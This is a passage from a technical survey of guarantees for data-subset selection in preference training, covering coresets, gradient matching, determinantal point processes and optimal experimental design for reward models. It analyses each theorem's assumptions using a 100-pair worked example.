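A penalty on large parameters makes small coresets easier to guarantee. The penalty adds to the total loss at every θ except zero, which limits any single pair's share of that total. *On Coresets for Regularized Loss Minimization* (2019) shows that uniform random sampling with such a penalty produces coresets of nearly the smallest possible size. Mai, Musco and Rao (2021), in *Coresets for Classification*, prove that the size must still grow as a power of the pool's size if the penalty's weight grows more slowly than the pool. *No Dimensional Sampling Coresets for Classification* (2024) gives a limit on sensitivity that depends on the penalty and the scale of the data but not on the number of features. The formula for this limit never gives a value below 341, so S/ε² is at least 34,100 for ε = 0.1.

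However, the penalty weakens the guarantee for small groups. The permitted error is now a percentage of the sum of the loss and the penalty, so a heavy enough penalty makes the permitted error larger than the refusal pairs' entire contribution to the loss.

Experimental results differ on how much sensitivity sampling helps. Munteanu and colleagues' method approximated the loss better than uniform sampling on all three of their datasets. On network intrusions, its error fell below 4%, while uniform sampling's stayed above 15%. *A Coreset Learning Reality Check* (2023) found uniform sampling competitive with the specialised methods for logistic regression, even with very weak regularization. The advantage probably depends on whether a few unusual points determine the fit. Munteanu and colleagues construct a dataset of 100,002 points in which two extreme points keep the best coefficient at zero.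 In 1,000 runs of stochastic gradient descent, which also relies on random samples, half of the fitted coefficients were above 107.

One can also object that nobody needs accuracy at every parameter setting. *Refined Coreset Selection* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in judging a subset only by the model it produces. Its algorithm trains a network on a candidate subset, measures the network's loss on the full dataset, changes the subset and repeats. This measures more directly what the developer wants to know, but it requires labels for the whole pool and repeated training. The paper's theorem is about the convergence of the search, so it does not bound the loss in advance.

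### The k-center bound

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, also give a guarantee for a single trained model, but theirs needs no labels during selection. They choose images for annotators to label so that every image in the pool is within a distance δ of a selected one. Minimizing this covering radius δ for a given number of selected images is the k-center problem. A greedy algorithm that always adds the image farthest from those already selected gets a radius at most twice the smallest possible.

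Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

|average loss on the pool − average loss on the subset| ≤ δ(λ₁ + λ₂LC) + √(L² log(1/γ)/(2n)),

where n is the size of the pool and C is the number of classes. It assumes that

- the items in the pool are independent draws from one distribution;
- for fixed parameters and a fixed label, the loss changes by at most λ₁ per unit of distance between inputs;
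- the probability of each label changes by at most λ₂ per unit of distance;
- the loss never exceeds L;
- the trained model has zero loss on every selected item.

The proof compares each item with its nearest selected neighbour. The neighbour has zero loss, so if the item has the same label, its loss is at most δλ₁. The item may have a different label. Because the two items' label probabilities differ by at most δλ₂ per class, this possibility adds at most δλ₂LC. The square-root term covers chance variation in the labels.

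Sener and Savarese concede that zero loss is "not an entirely realistic assumption". In preference training, zero loss is impossible because the logistic loss approaches zero only as the chosen response's lead grows without limit. The loss is 0.049 at a lead of three points and 0.007 at a lead of five. Larger leads also make the loss more sensitive to distance. If the vectors z have length at most 1, a lead of five points requires a θ of length at least 5, and the loss can then change by almost 5 per unit of distance. With a covering radius of 0.36, the λ₁ term alone is about 1.8, whereas a model that has learned nothing has a loss of 0.69.

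The proof also requires zero loss on every label that a selected item could have received, not just the one the annotators gave, because it averages over the possible labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, either response has a positive probability of being preferred. If annotators prefer one response 73% of the time, the expected loss on that pair is at least 0.58 for any model.

The theorem does not cover the usual training loss for images either. Sener and Savarese prove it for networks with a loss based on the distance between predicted and true probabilities, and state that it does not extend to cross-entropy, whose two-class form is the logistic loss. For a deep network, λ₁ contains a factor α for every layer, where α limits the total size of the weights entering a neuron. They note that rescaling the weights can make α as small as desired without changing the predicted labels. But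 this rescaling also pushes the predicted probabilities toward equality, which contradicts the assumption of zero loss.

In the 100-pair example, with distance equal to 1 minus similarity, a subset has a radius of 0 if it includes a pair from each group and 1 if it omits any group. The farthest-first algorithm therefore selects a refusal pair by its third choice, however rare refusals are. It would select a garbled pair just as readily. To limit the effect of such outliers, Sener and Savarese also offer a version that may leave one item in 10,000 uncovered, or ten in a pool of 100,000.

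### Matching the gradient

Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, compare gradients instead of losses. Their method, CRAIG, assigns every item in the pool to the selected item with the most similar gradient, and weights each selected item by the number assigned to it. By the triangle inequality, the error in the total gradient is at most the sum of the individual mismatches:

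‖Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ) − Σⱼ wⱼ∇ℓⱼ(θ)‖ ≤ Σᵢ minⱼ ‖∇ℓᵢ(θ) − ∇ℓⱼ(θ)‖,

where i runs over the pool and j over the subset. To cover the whole of training, they replace each mismatch with its largest value over all allowed θ. Minimizing the resulting sum is a facility-location problem, so the greedy algorithm applies, although its 63% refers to the reduction in the sum and not to the error that remains.

For logistic regression, the mismatch between two items is at most a constant times the distance between their features, if the parameters are bounded and the items have the same label. Preference pairs automatically meet the same-label condition because z already includes the label. If all the vectors have length at most 1, the mismatch is at most ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ · (1 + ‖θ‖/4). But reversing a label turns z into −z, so this bound can be calculated only after labelling.

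If the loss is strongly convex, a small gradient error keeps the final model's parameters close to the pool's best. Training on the subset stops where the subset's gradient is zero, so the pool's gradient there is at most the error ε. Strong convexity means that the slope rises by at least some amount c for each unit of distance from the minimum, so where the slope is small, the minimum is near. With some smoothness assumptions, Mirzasoleiman and colleagues prove that training on the subset converges to within 2ε/c of the pool's best parameters, in as many passes as training on the full pool would take. Each pass is shorter because the subset is smaller.

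The guarantee is weak because c can be very small. Logistic regression gets little curvature from pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so a general guarantee has to rely on the penalty's curvature. In their experiments, the penalty's coefficient was 0.00001. If the gradient error is 0.01 per example and only the penalty's curvature counts, the theorem places the solution within 2,000 units of the best parameters, which is too loose to restrict the solution in practice.

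CRAIG did much better than this in their tests. Training on a tenth of the 581,012 examples in the forest data, selected by CRAIG, reached the same training loss as training on the full set, about three times faster. Training on a random tenth did not reach that loss. CRAIG's subsets also had smaller gradient error than random subsets of equal size. They acknowledge that in the worst case an accurate gradient may require nearly the whole pool.

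The gradient error can be small even when the subset leaves out a whole group. Suppose each of the three groups has its own feature, and the subset omits the refusals and transfers their weight to a tone pair. At the start of training, when θ is zero, the error is 3% of the pool's gradient. Once the model has a lead of five points on tone and code, those pairs contribute little to the gradient, and the error is 86% of it. The absolute error has fallen slightly, so it would still be within any fixed limit ε that it met at the start.

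Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem in instruction tuning. They split the loss into one part for knowledge and one for following instructions, and observe that large gradient errors in the two parts can cancel in the total. Their method therefore minimizes the sum of the sizes of the two errors. A developer could do the same with groups of preference pairs, if the groups are known.

With deep networks, CRAIG loses the advantage of selecting once before training. The gradients change as the network learns, so Mirzasoleiman and colleagues select a new subset every epoch or every few epochs. They compare examples by their last-layer gradients. Their bound for networks includes a constant that remains even when two examples have identical last-layer gradients.

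### Covering a space with many dimensions

The k-center bound and CRAIG's bound for logistic regression are both small only if most of the pool lies close to the subset. With many dimensions this takes an enormous number of points. A ball of radius δ in d dimensions has δᵈ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. To cover the larger ball, N smaller ones must have at least the same total volume, so

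δ ≥ N^(−1/d).

With 30,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the radius is at least 0.99, while a single point at the centre gives a radius of 1. Halving the radius would take at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points. Points selected from the pool can give an even larger radius than the single point at the centre, because random points in such a ball are almost all near its surface and far from each other. If the pool fills the ball evenly and the 30,000 points are selected at random, a typical item is about 1.3 away from the nearest selected point.

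The usual reply is that real data have a low intrinsic dimension. An embedding may have 1,000 coordinates, but if the data vary in only ten independent ways, they lie close to a ten-dimensional surface. The limit for 30,000 points is then about 0.36. Tightly clustered data are even easier to cover. In the 100-pair example, three points cover everything, whatever the number of coordinates.

This reply is reasonable and may explain why covering methods work at all. But 0.36 is still a large radius when the bound multiplies it by λ₁, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as many points. Also, even if most of the pool lies near a low-dimensional surface, rare groups may not, and the k-center radius depends on the farthest item.

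### The guarantee that random selection already has

Uniform random selection has a guarantee that does not depend on distance, dimension or smoothness. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the difference between the average loss on m randomly selected pairs and the average on the pool. With 95% probability it is at most

√(log(40)/(2m)).

For 30,000 pairs this is about 0.008, however large the pool is. The ten-dimensional covering bound with λ₁ = 1 and no variation in labels is 0.36, about 45 times as large. Reducing it to 0.008 would take around 10²¹ points. To give a better guarantee about the average loss, a diversity-based method needs a bound below 0.008.

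The comparison somewhat favors random selection, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a single model chosen without looking at the sample. Training fits the model to the sample, and the k-center theorem covers that trained model directly. Extending the guarantee for random selection to a million candidate models at once raises the error only to 0.017. For all linear models with 1,000 features, the error is on the order of √(1,000/30,000), or 0.18, up to constants and logarithms. The sample needed for random selection therefore also grows with the number of features, but roughly in proportion, while the number of points needed to cover a space grows exponentially.

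Large random samples also include most small groups. If a group makes up one pair in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 contains at least one such pair about 95% of the time. Random sampling is less reliable with small budgets. For ten pairs, Hoeffding's limit is 0.43, and the sample usually contains no refusals.

If the developer can identify the refusal pairs, they can fix this by keeping both with a weight of 1, drawing the other eight at random from the remaining 98, and giving each of those eight a weight of 98/8. The subset then always contains the refusals, and the limit on the error in the average rises only from 0.43 to 0.47.

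## Determinantal point processes: a guarantee about spread and sampling variance

A developer can set the refusal pairs aside by hand only if they know which pairs those are. A determinantal point process (DPP) draws random subsets that favour variety, and it needs only a measure of similarity between items, not group labels. Physicists first used DPPs to model fermions, particles that never share a state.

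Some developers draw a random subset from a DPP, and the theorems for this use concern the variance of loss estimates. Others search for the single most probable subset, and the theorems for that use concern only how close the search comes to the highest score.

### Probability from a determinant

Let L be a matrix whose entry Lᵢⱼ is the similarity of items i and j. L must be positive semidefinite, which means that its entries are the inner products of some set of vectors, one for each item. A DPP gives the subset S the probability

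P(S) = det(L_S) / det(I + L),

where L_S keeps only the rows and columns of the items in S, and I is the identity matrix. The size of the subset is random. A k-DPP allows only subsets of exactly k items and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.

For two items, the determinant is LᵢᵢLⱼⱼ − Lᵢⱼ². If each item has similarity 1 to itself and similarity s to the other, this equals 1 − s². The determinant is 1 for unrelated items, 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5, 0.19 at 0.9, and 0 for identical items, so identical items are never selected together.

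*Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) describes the determinant as the squared volume that the items' vectors span. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 span a square with an area of 1, while two that point in nearly the same direction span a parallelogram with an area near 0. A developer can favor certain items by lengthening their vectors, which raises the volume of every subset that includes them.

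### The 100 pairs

In the pool of 90 tone pairs, 8 code pairs and 2 refusal pairs, a 2-DPP never selects two pairs from the same group, and all other selections are equally likely. Of the 90·8 + 90·2 + 8·2 = 916 possible selections, 196 include a refusal pair, so the 2-DPP selects a refusal pair about 21% of the time, compared with 4% for uniform random selection and 0% for the greedy facility-location algorithm. A 3-DPP always selects one pair from each group.

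A 4-DPP does not exist for this pool because the vectors point in only three directions, so any four of them span zero volume. The same limit applies to real data if similarity is the inner product of two embeddings. If the embeddings have 1,000 coordinates, a k-DPP cannot select more than 1,000 items.

To select ten pairs, we set the similarity between pairs in the same group to 0.9 instead of 1. The table compares the average results of uniform selection and of a 10-DPP, along with the 10-DPP's most probable selection.

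| Group | Uniform sample | 10-DPP sample | Most probable ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 9.0 | 7.9 | 4 |
| Code | 0.8 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2 |

The most probable set of ten pairs has the same composition as the spread-out ten from the earlier comparison. A typical sample contains more tone pairs, because the pool offers far more ways to choose eight of them than four. It includes at least one refusal pair 66% of the time, compared with 19% for uniform selection. Sampling from a DPP therefore gives a mild correction in favour of small groups, while searching for the most probable set gives a strong one.

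### Undoing the distortion

Both uses change the proportions of the data. On average, refusals make up 11% of a 2-DPP sample but only 2% of the pool. The developer may want this, but it distorts any estimate of the pool's loss.

A random sample can be corrected, as in sensitivity sampling, by dividing each selected pair's loss by πᵢ, the probability that the sample includes that pair. A tone pair appears in 10 of the 916 possible selections, so its weight is 91.6. A code pair appears in 92, for a weight of 9.96, and a refusal pair in 98, for a weight of 9.35. *Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets* (Tremblay, Barthelmé and Amblard, 2018) uses this weighting to make the estimate right on average. On average, the weights also cancel the refusals' extra influence in training.

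This remedy cannot be applied to the most probable set. That set is chosen deterministically, so its items have no inclusion probabilities to divide by.

Every sample from the 3-DPP is the exact coreset from the previous section, with weights 90, 8 and 2, and drawing it doesn't require a list of the groups.

### Lower variance than what?

Being right on average is of little use if individual samples are far off. Tremblay and colleagues prove two results about variance. In a DPP, the chance of selecting both i and j is

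πᵢπⱼ − Kᵢⱼ², with K = L(I + L)⁻¹.

The probability that a DPP selects both items i and j is never above πᵢπⱼ, the probability under independent selection. So if no losses are negative, the variance of the weighted loss is no higher than if each item were included independently with the same probability πᵢ. Tremblay and colleagues also show that projective DPPs, in which L is a projection matrix and the sample size is fixed, have a variance no higher than the same number of independent draws with replacement and matching probabilities. For other k-DPPs, they leave open whether the variance is always lower than that of independent selection conditioned on choosing exactly k items.

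Both theorems compare the DPP with independent sampling at the same inclusion probabilities. Developers are more likely to wonder whether the DPP beats uniform sampling without replacement, and the answer depends on the loss. The next table gives the standard deviation of the estimated total loss for samples of two pairs, when the loss is 1 on some groups and 0 on the others.

| Pairs with a loss of 1 | True total | 2-DPP | Independent draws, same probabilities | Uniform, without replacement |
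|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 2 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 9.8 |
| Tone only | 90 | 12.0 | 64.8 | 21.1 |
| All | 100 | 10.8 | 57.8 | 0 |

The 2-DPP does better than independent draws in all three cases, but worse than uniform sampling when every pair has the same loss. In that case, uniform sampling always gives exactly 100. The 2-DPP usually gives about 101, but it gives 19 when the sample is one code pair and one refusal pair. Dividing by the sum of the weights would remove this error but introduce a slight bias.

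### Smaller coresets, in few dimensions

A strong coreset has to be accurate at every parameter setting, so low variance for one model is not enough. Tremblay and colleagues prove that a k-DPP sample is a strong coreset if it is large enough and each item's inclusion probability is proportional to its sensitivity. With total sensitivity 3, as in the example, and an error of 10%, the theorem requires at least 126,000 pairs for 95% confidence, before allowing for the number of parameters. They call the result "in a sense disappointing" because it uses only the inclusion probabilities and ignores the repulsion between similar items, so it cannot show any benefit from variety.

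It is also hard to apply, because it requires more than the upper bounds on the sensitivities that are enough for independent sampling. Tremblay and colleagues built the DPPs in their clustering and linear regression experiments from similarity matrices chosen by rule of thumb. These DPPs still outperformed independent sampling, including sampling with exact sensitivities in the two cases where a formula for them exists.

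*Small coresets via negative dependence* (Bardenet, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof that a DPP coreset can be smaller than any based on independent draws. When m items are drawn independently, the error shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/2), which is also the rate in Hoeffding's inequality. For a DPP built from polynomials on d-dimensional data, the paper proves that the error shrinks almost as fast as m^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes the following numbers of items.

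| Method | Dimensions | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | any | 10,000 |
| DPP | 2 | 464 |
| DPP | 4 | 1,585 |
| DPP | 10 | 4,329 |
| DPP | 1,000 | 9,908 |

The saving is large in two dimensions and almost nothing in the 1,000 or more dimensions of a typical embedding. Bardenet and colleagues saw the same pattern in clustering experiments. On 1,024 points in a square, the DPPs' error shrank roughly as m^(−3/4), as the formula predicts for d = 2. On images of handwritten digits reduced to four dimensions, the DPPs still did better than independent sampling, but the advantage disappeared as dimensions were added.

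They suggest reducing the dimension of the data first. This would help preference training only if the loss on a pair depended smoothly on the few remaining coordinates. If the reduction mapped tone pairs and refusal pairs to the same place, the DPP could no longer distinguish them.

The theorem also requires the pool to be a set of independent draws from a distribution that covers much of a box-shaped region, and the developer needs a good estimate of its density. Every item must keep a reasonable chance of selection, since otherwise some weights would be enormous. The losses must be smooth, and a guarantee on percentage error also requires the average loss to stay above some positive constant, which holds for the logistic loss if the parameters are bounded. Drawing the sample takes on the order of nm² operations for a pool of n items, and a general similarity matrix first needs a decomposition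 that takes about n³ operations, or 10¹⁵ for 100,000 pairs.

Dividing the square into m cells and drawing one point from each was simpler and did even better, with an error that shrank in proportion to 1/m. When a developer can divide the pool into meaningful groups, sampling from each group may be better than using a DPP, but empty cells make the method hard to use in high dimensions.

### Searching for the most probable set

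Many applications look for the set with the largest determinant instead of sampling. *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) notes that finding this set is NP-hard, so developers usually build it greedily, adding the item that raises log det(L_S) the most. Hu, Sremac and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Maximum Determinant Principal Submatrices via Hadamard Bounds and Projection Methods*, give an exact algorithm for small and moderate problems. They also connect the search to experimental design, where statisticians maximize the determinant of the information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data determine the parameters.

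The log-determinant is submodular and is zero for the empty set, as the 63% guarantee requires, but it often fails the guarantee's other condition, that the score be monotone. Adding an item multiplies the determinant by the squared distance between the item's vector and the space that the selected vectors span. If this distance is below 1, the logarithm is negative and the score falls. *Learning on Bandwidth Constrained Multi-Source Data with MIMO-inspired DPP MAP Inference* (2023) states the 63% ratio for greedy search without mentioning that the score must be monotone.

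The squared distance is never smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of L, so the score is monotone if every eigenvalue is at least 1. It may not be if some are below 1. When every item has similarity 1 to itself, the eigenvalues average exactly 1, so some must be below 1 unless all items are unrelated. The log-determinant is also never positive when self-similarity is 1, so a guarantee of reaching some fraction of the best score makes no sense. In the example with similarity 0.9, the best ten pairs have a log-determinant of −12.9, and 63% of that is −8.1, which is higher than the best possible score.

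The standard fix is to add the identity matrix and maximize log det(I + L_S). This raises every eigenvalue by 1, so the score becomes monotone and the theorem applies, but it also weakens the repulsion. In the original example, where pairs in the same group are identical, two tone pairs now score log 3, while the best two pairs score log 4. The two tone pairs therefore reach 79% of the best score, which satisfies the 75% guarantee for two items, even though they have zero probability under the DPP. The representative ten, which contains no refusals, also satisfies the guarantee, with 69% of the best score against a required 65%.

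Adding a larger multiple of the identity weakens the repulsion further. If we add 100 times the identity and rescale the matrix so that its smallest eigenvalue is 1, ten tone pairs reach 97% of the best score. Greedy search still finds the best ten pairs under all these scores, so the problem is what the ratio rules out, not the algorithm.

Without this repair, the guarantees for the determinant are weak. In *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019), Bıyık, Anari and colleagues give an algorithm that selects k items whose determinant is at most eᵏ times smaller than the largest possible. For ten items, that factor is about 22,000. They cite a proof that the factor must grow exponentially with k for any efficient algorithm, and an even looser guarantee for greedy search. In their tests, the new algorithm matched or beat greedy search in 93% of runs with three items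 and 97% with twenty, but they used greedy search in their main experiments because it is much faster. *Adaptive Determinantal Client Scheduling in Federated Learning* (2026) also uses a greedy algorithm and more cautiously calls such methods heuristics.

### Preference questions for robots

Bıyık and colleagues apply the greedy search to preference data in robotics. Their system shows a person two robot movements and asks which is better. The reward is linear in a few features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. The answers follow the softmax noise model, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry model. To save time, the system chooses ten questions at once and updates its estimate only after the person has answered all ten.

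A question's score is the volume it is expected to remove. The system starts with a probability distribution over possible reward weights. If people never made mistakes, each answer would rule out every weight vector on one side of a plane, and the best question would cut the remaining distribution in half. When answers are noisy, the system multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the chance that a person with those weights would give that answer. The volume removed is how much the total probability falls before the system rescales it to one.

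The DPP combines these scores with the similarity between questions:

Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ^γ · sᵢⱼ · qⱼ^γ.

Here qᵢ is the volume that question i is expected to remove, and the similarity sᵢⱼ depends on the distance between the two questions' feature differences, which are the vectors z in the linear reward model. A higher γ gives the scores more weight relative to variety. Swapping a question's two options turns z into −z, so the similarity between a question and its reversed copy can be very low.

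Their theorem compares the method with the best adaptive strategy, which may choose each question after seeing all earlier answers. With batches of k questions, the method removes at least 1 − δ times as much volume as the best strategy after asking k·ln(1/δ) times as many questions. For example, if the best strategy asks 20 questions, then with batches of ten and δ = 0.05, the method is guaranteed to remove at least 95% as much volume after about 600 questions, or 30 times as many.

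The theorem uses the same assumptions as *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018). It assumes a linear reward and softmax noise, and it does not account for errors from considering a finite sample of questions, representing the distribution by random samples, or solving the optimization problem imperfectly.

The proof does not depend on variety. The greedy search begins each batch with the question that removes the most volume, and the proof treats the other nine as removing nothing. A batch with ten copies of that first question would satisfy the same bound. The search's first choice also requires γ above zero. In the driving task, Bıyık and colleagues set γ = 0 after tuning, which makes all questions tie for first place.

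Removing volume also doesn't guarantee learning. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that a question with two identical options maximizes the volume-removal objective. Every weight vector gives each answer a 50% chance, so either answer removes half of the volume but leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged. The system could therefore satisfy the theorem and learn nothing about the reward. The paper proposes maximizing the expected information about the weights instead, which is zero for a question with identical options.

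The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Bıyık and colleagues simulated four tasks, including driving and reaching for an object with a robot arm, with 100 randomly generated reward functions for each. After 30 questions, the DPP method's estimated weights were closer in direction to the true ones than those of four other batch methods, except for one tie. The tied method repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the less informative one. The simulated users never made mistakes, although the theorem assumes noisy answers.

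In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) replaced volume removal with expected information and simulated five tasks. In four, the DPP method was the best batch method and learned faster than random questioning. In the fifth, landing a spacecraft, the method that discards similar questions did better. They also had ten people answer 150 questions in each of two tasks, but chose those questions by discarding similar ones rather than with a DPP.

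## Optimal experimental design: a guarantee about the reward parameters

The questions for robots were used to learn the weights of a linear reward. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, chooses data to estimate such weights as accurately as possible. For preference data, this gives a stronger guarantee than submodular scores, coresets or DPPs do, because it limits the error of the learned reward, including on pairs that nobody has labelled. A coreset can at best reproduce the fit to the whole pool, and if the pool's labels are few or noisy, that fit may be far from what annotators really prefer. Optimal design addresses the third claim in the chain without relying on the first two, but the standard results need a linear reward and a supply of new labels.

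### The information in a comparison

With a linear reward θ·φ(x, y) on fixed features, annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model prefer the first response with probability p = σ(θ·z), where z is again the difference in features. The Fisher information of a label on this pair, which measures how much the label contributes to an estimate of θ, is the matrix

p(1 − p) · z zᵀ.

The factor z zᵀ depends on which features the pair compares. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when annotators are evenly split, 0.20 when one response's reward is one point higher, and 0.045 when it is three points higher. If annotators nearly always choose the same response, another label adds little information about the size of the reward difference.

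The information matrices of the T labels sum to H. When T is large, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, which minimizes the logistic loss, has an error covariance of about H⁻¹. The estimated reward gap on any pair z, labelled or not, then has a standard error of about √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

H does not depend on which response wins, so a developer can compare sets of pairs before collecting any labels. But the factor p(1 − p) in H depends on θ. Some methods drop this factor and use only the sum of the matrices z zᵀ, as if every comparison were equally uncertain. Others start from a rough estimate of θ and update it as labels arrive.

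### Two criteria with one solution

A design assigns each candidate pair z a share π(z) of the labels. Without the factor p(1 − p), the average information per label is V = Σ π(z) z zᵀ.

A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of V, which minimizes the volume of the ellipsoid of plausible θ values around the estimate. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z over all candidate pairs, which limits the error on the pair where the estimate is worst.

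Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria have the same solution. At that solution, the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z is d, the number of features. There is a short proof when the candidate pairs span all d dimensions.

1. For any design, the average of zᵀV⁻¹z, weighted by the shares, is the trace of V⁻¹V, which is d. The largest value can therefore never be below d.
2. Moving a small fraction of the labels to a pair z changes log det V at a rate of zᵀV⁻¹z − d. At the D-optimal design no such move raises the determinant, so zᵀV⁻¹z is at most d for every pair.
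3. The largest value is then exactly d, the lowest possible, which makes the design G-optimal as well. The converse holds because log det V is concave, so a design that no small move can improve is the best overall.

In the 100-pair example, if each group has its own feature, z is (1, 0, 0) for tone, (0, 1, 0) for code and (0, 0, 1) for refusals. The determinant is the product of the three groups' shares of the labels, which is largest when each group gets a third. For a pair in any group, zᵀV⁻¹z is 1 divided by the group's share, so it is 3 for every group, as expected from the theorem. Labelling in the pool's proportions would make it 50 for refusals. The factor p(1 − p) would not change the D-optimal shares here, because it multiplies the determinant by the same constant for every design.

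This calculation does not use the sizes of the groups. More generally, the value d does not depend on the number of candidate pairs, so adding a million near-copies of the tone pairs would not make the other rewards harder to learn.

### From the design to an error rate

Papers on preference data state two rates, √(d/T) and d/√T, which bound different quantities. The derivation below omits constants, logarithms and the factor p(1 − p).

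Fitting d parameters to T labels gives an average squared error of about d/T on the labelled pairs:

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ V (θ̂ − θ) ≤ d/T.

The left side is the squared error in the reward gap, averaged over the labels, so a typical error is √(d/T). To cover each candidate pair individually, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits its error into two factors:

|z·(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ √(zᵀV⁻¹z) · √((θ̂ − θ)ᵀ V (θ̂ − θ)) ≤ √d · √(d/T) = d/√T.

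The first factor is at most √d by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, and the second is the average error from before, so the rate d/√T holds for every candidate pair at once. For a single pair that the developer picks before seeing any labels, the standard error is again only about √(d/T).

With d = 1,000 features and T = 100,000 labels, √(d/T) is 0.1 and d/√T is about 3.2. Reducing d/√T to 0.1 would take 100 million labels.

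### What each theorem bounds

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, bound the simple regret. This is the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward from a list, measured on the prompt where the loss is largest. They compute the design without the factor p(1 − p) and prove that the regret is at most of order d/√T. They also prove that no method has a better worst-case rate.

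However, the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of almost 18,000. The upper bound is about 30·d/√T before a logarithmic factor, and the lower bound is about d/(594√T). Rewards in this setting lie between −1 and 1, so the regret cannot exceed 2 anyway. With 1,000 features, the upper bound does not fall below 2 until T exceeds 225 million.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the factor p(1 − p) and re-estimate it after each label. They point out that a design without this factor, like that of Scheid and colleagues, may not be optimal. They bound the information-weighted average error at a rate of √(d/T). They then use this result to derive a bound on the policy, and that bound also depends on how well the labelled comparisons cover the features of the best policy's responses.

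Liu and colleagues choose annotators as well as pairs. Each annotator has a reliability β, which multiplies the reward gap inside σ, so the information in a label becomes β²p(1 − p)·z zᵀ. For a gap of one point, β²p(1 − p) is 0.20 at β = 1, 0.42 at β = 2 and 0.17 at β = 5, so the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. Someone who always chose the better response would reveal which response has the higher reward but not by how much.

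The experiment used 42,306 comparisons, with 3,072 fixed features from a language model and a budget of 5,000 labels. At that size √(d/T) is 0.78 and d/√T is 43, so the theoretical guarantee is weak. The learned reward was then used to choose among two to four human-scored responses to each question. With batches of 50 labels, the responses chosen using the method had an average score of 69.7, compared with 68.7 when both pairs and annotators were random. D-optimal selection of pairs with random annotators did worse than fully random selection, scoring 68.4 with batches of 50, and 68.4 against 69.3 with batches of 100. Selecting pairs helped when the method also selected the annotators.

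Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) bound both the size of the error and the order of the responses. As Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, restate their results, the squared error in a reward gap is at most of order d²/T for pairwise comparisons. This is the rate d/√T again, squared. Their second bound limits the probability of ranking two items in the wrong order to

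2·exp(−T·κ₀²·Δ²/(2d)),

where Δ is the true reward gap and κ₀ is a positive constant from their assumptions. This probability falls exponentially with the number of labels, but it falls slowly for pairs with a small gap.

Kveton and colleagues adapt D-optimal design to DPO. According to Zhao and Jun's *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), Kveton and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the logits, which are the differences in implicit reward that go into the sigmoid σ. Zhao and Jun give d/√T as the typical rate for such results. The logits are closer to the language model than a separate reward is, but a small error in them on the candidate pairs does not by itself limit how the model responds to other prompts.

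Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that learns from comparisons between sequences of its own actions. Their method collects many pairs of sequences and uses a greedy log-determinant search to choose which pairs a person should compare. The theorem bounds cumulative regret, the total reward lost over T rounds of learning, at √(κd³T). Here κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 22 if reward gaps reach three points and 150 if they reach five. They also prove a bound of √(κd³/T) on the final policy, but only for an algorithm without optimal design.

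Adding the design makes the bound on cumulative regret slightly worse, by a constant factor, so the theorem does not show that choosing the comparisons helps. But in an experiment on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the version with optimal design performed best and needed far fewer comparisons. The preferences came from a built-in reward function, not a person.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a linear reward. It replaces z with g, the difference between the gradients of the two responses' implicit rewards with respect to the model's parameters. The method picks the pairs with the largest gᵀV⁻¹g for labeling, where V now comes from the gradients of the pairs already selected. The theorem limits the error in every reward difference to a multiple of √(gᵀV⁻¹g), plus a term that shrinks roughly as m^(−1/6), where m is the network's width,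 so halving that term takes a network about 64 times as wide.

The proof applies to fully connected networks that are so wide that their gradients barely change during training. The proof relies on two results, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one of them has not been proved for transformers, the architecture of current language models. They also rescale every gradient to length 1 and compress it to 8,192 numbers, steps that the theorem does not include.

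In their tests with three language models and two datasets, the selected pairs generally led to responses with higher average reward than pairs chosen at random or by two other active methods. For one model on summaries, the methods' average rewards were almost equal by the last round. A reward model replaced the annotators and also scored the final responses, so there could be no mismatch between the labels and the evaluation.

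| Work | What the theorem bounds | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scheid and colleagues | Reward lost in choosing from a list of responses, on the worst prompt | d/√T |
| Liu and colleagues | Information-weighted average error in the reward gaps | √(d/T) |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Largest squared error in a reward gap | d²/T |
| Kveton and colleagues | Error in the DPO logits | d/√T |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Total reward lost during T rounds of learning | √(κd³T) |
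| Lin and colleagues | Error in each reward difference, for a very wide network | None stated |

### What the theorems assume

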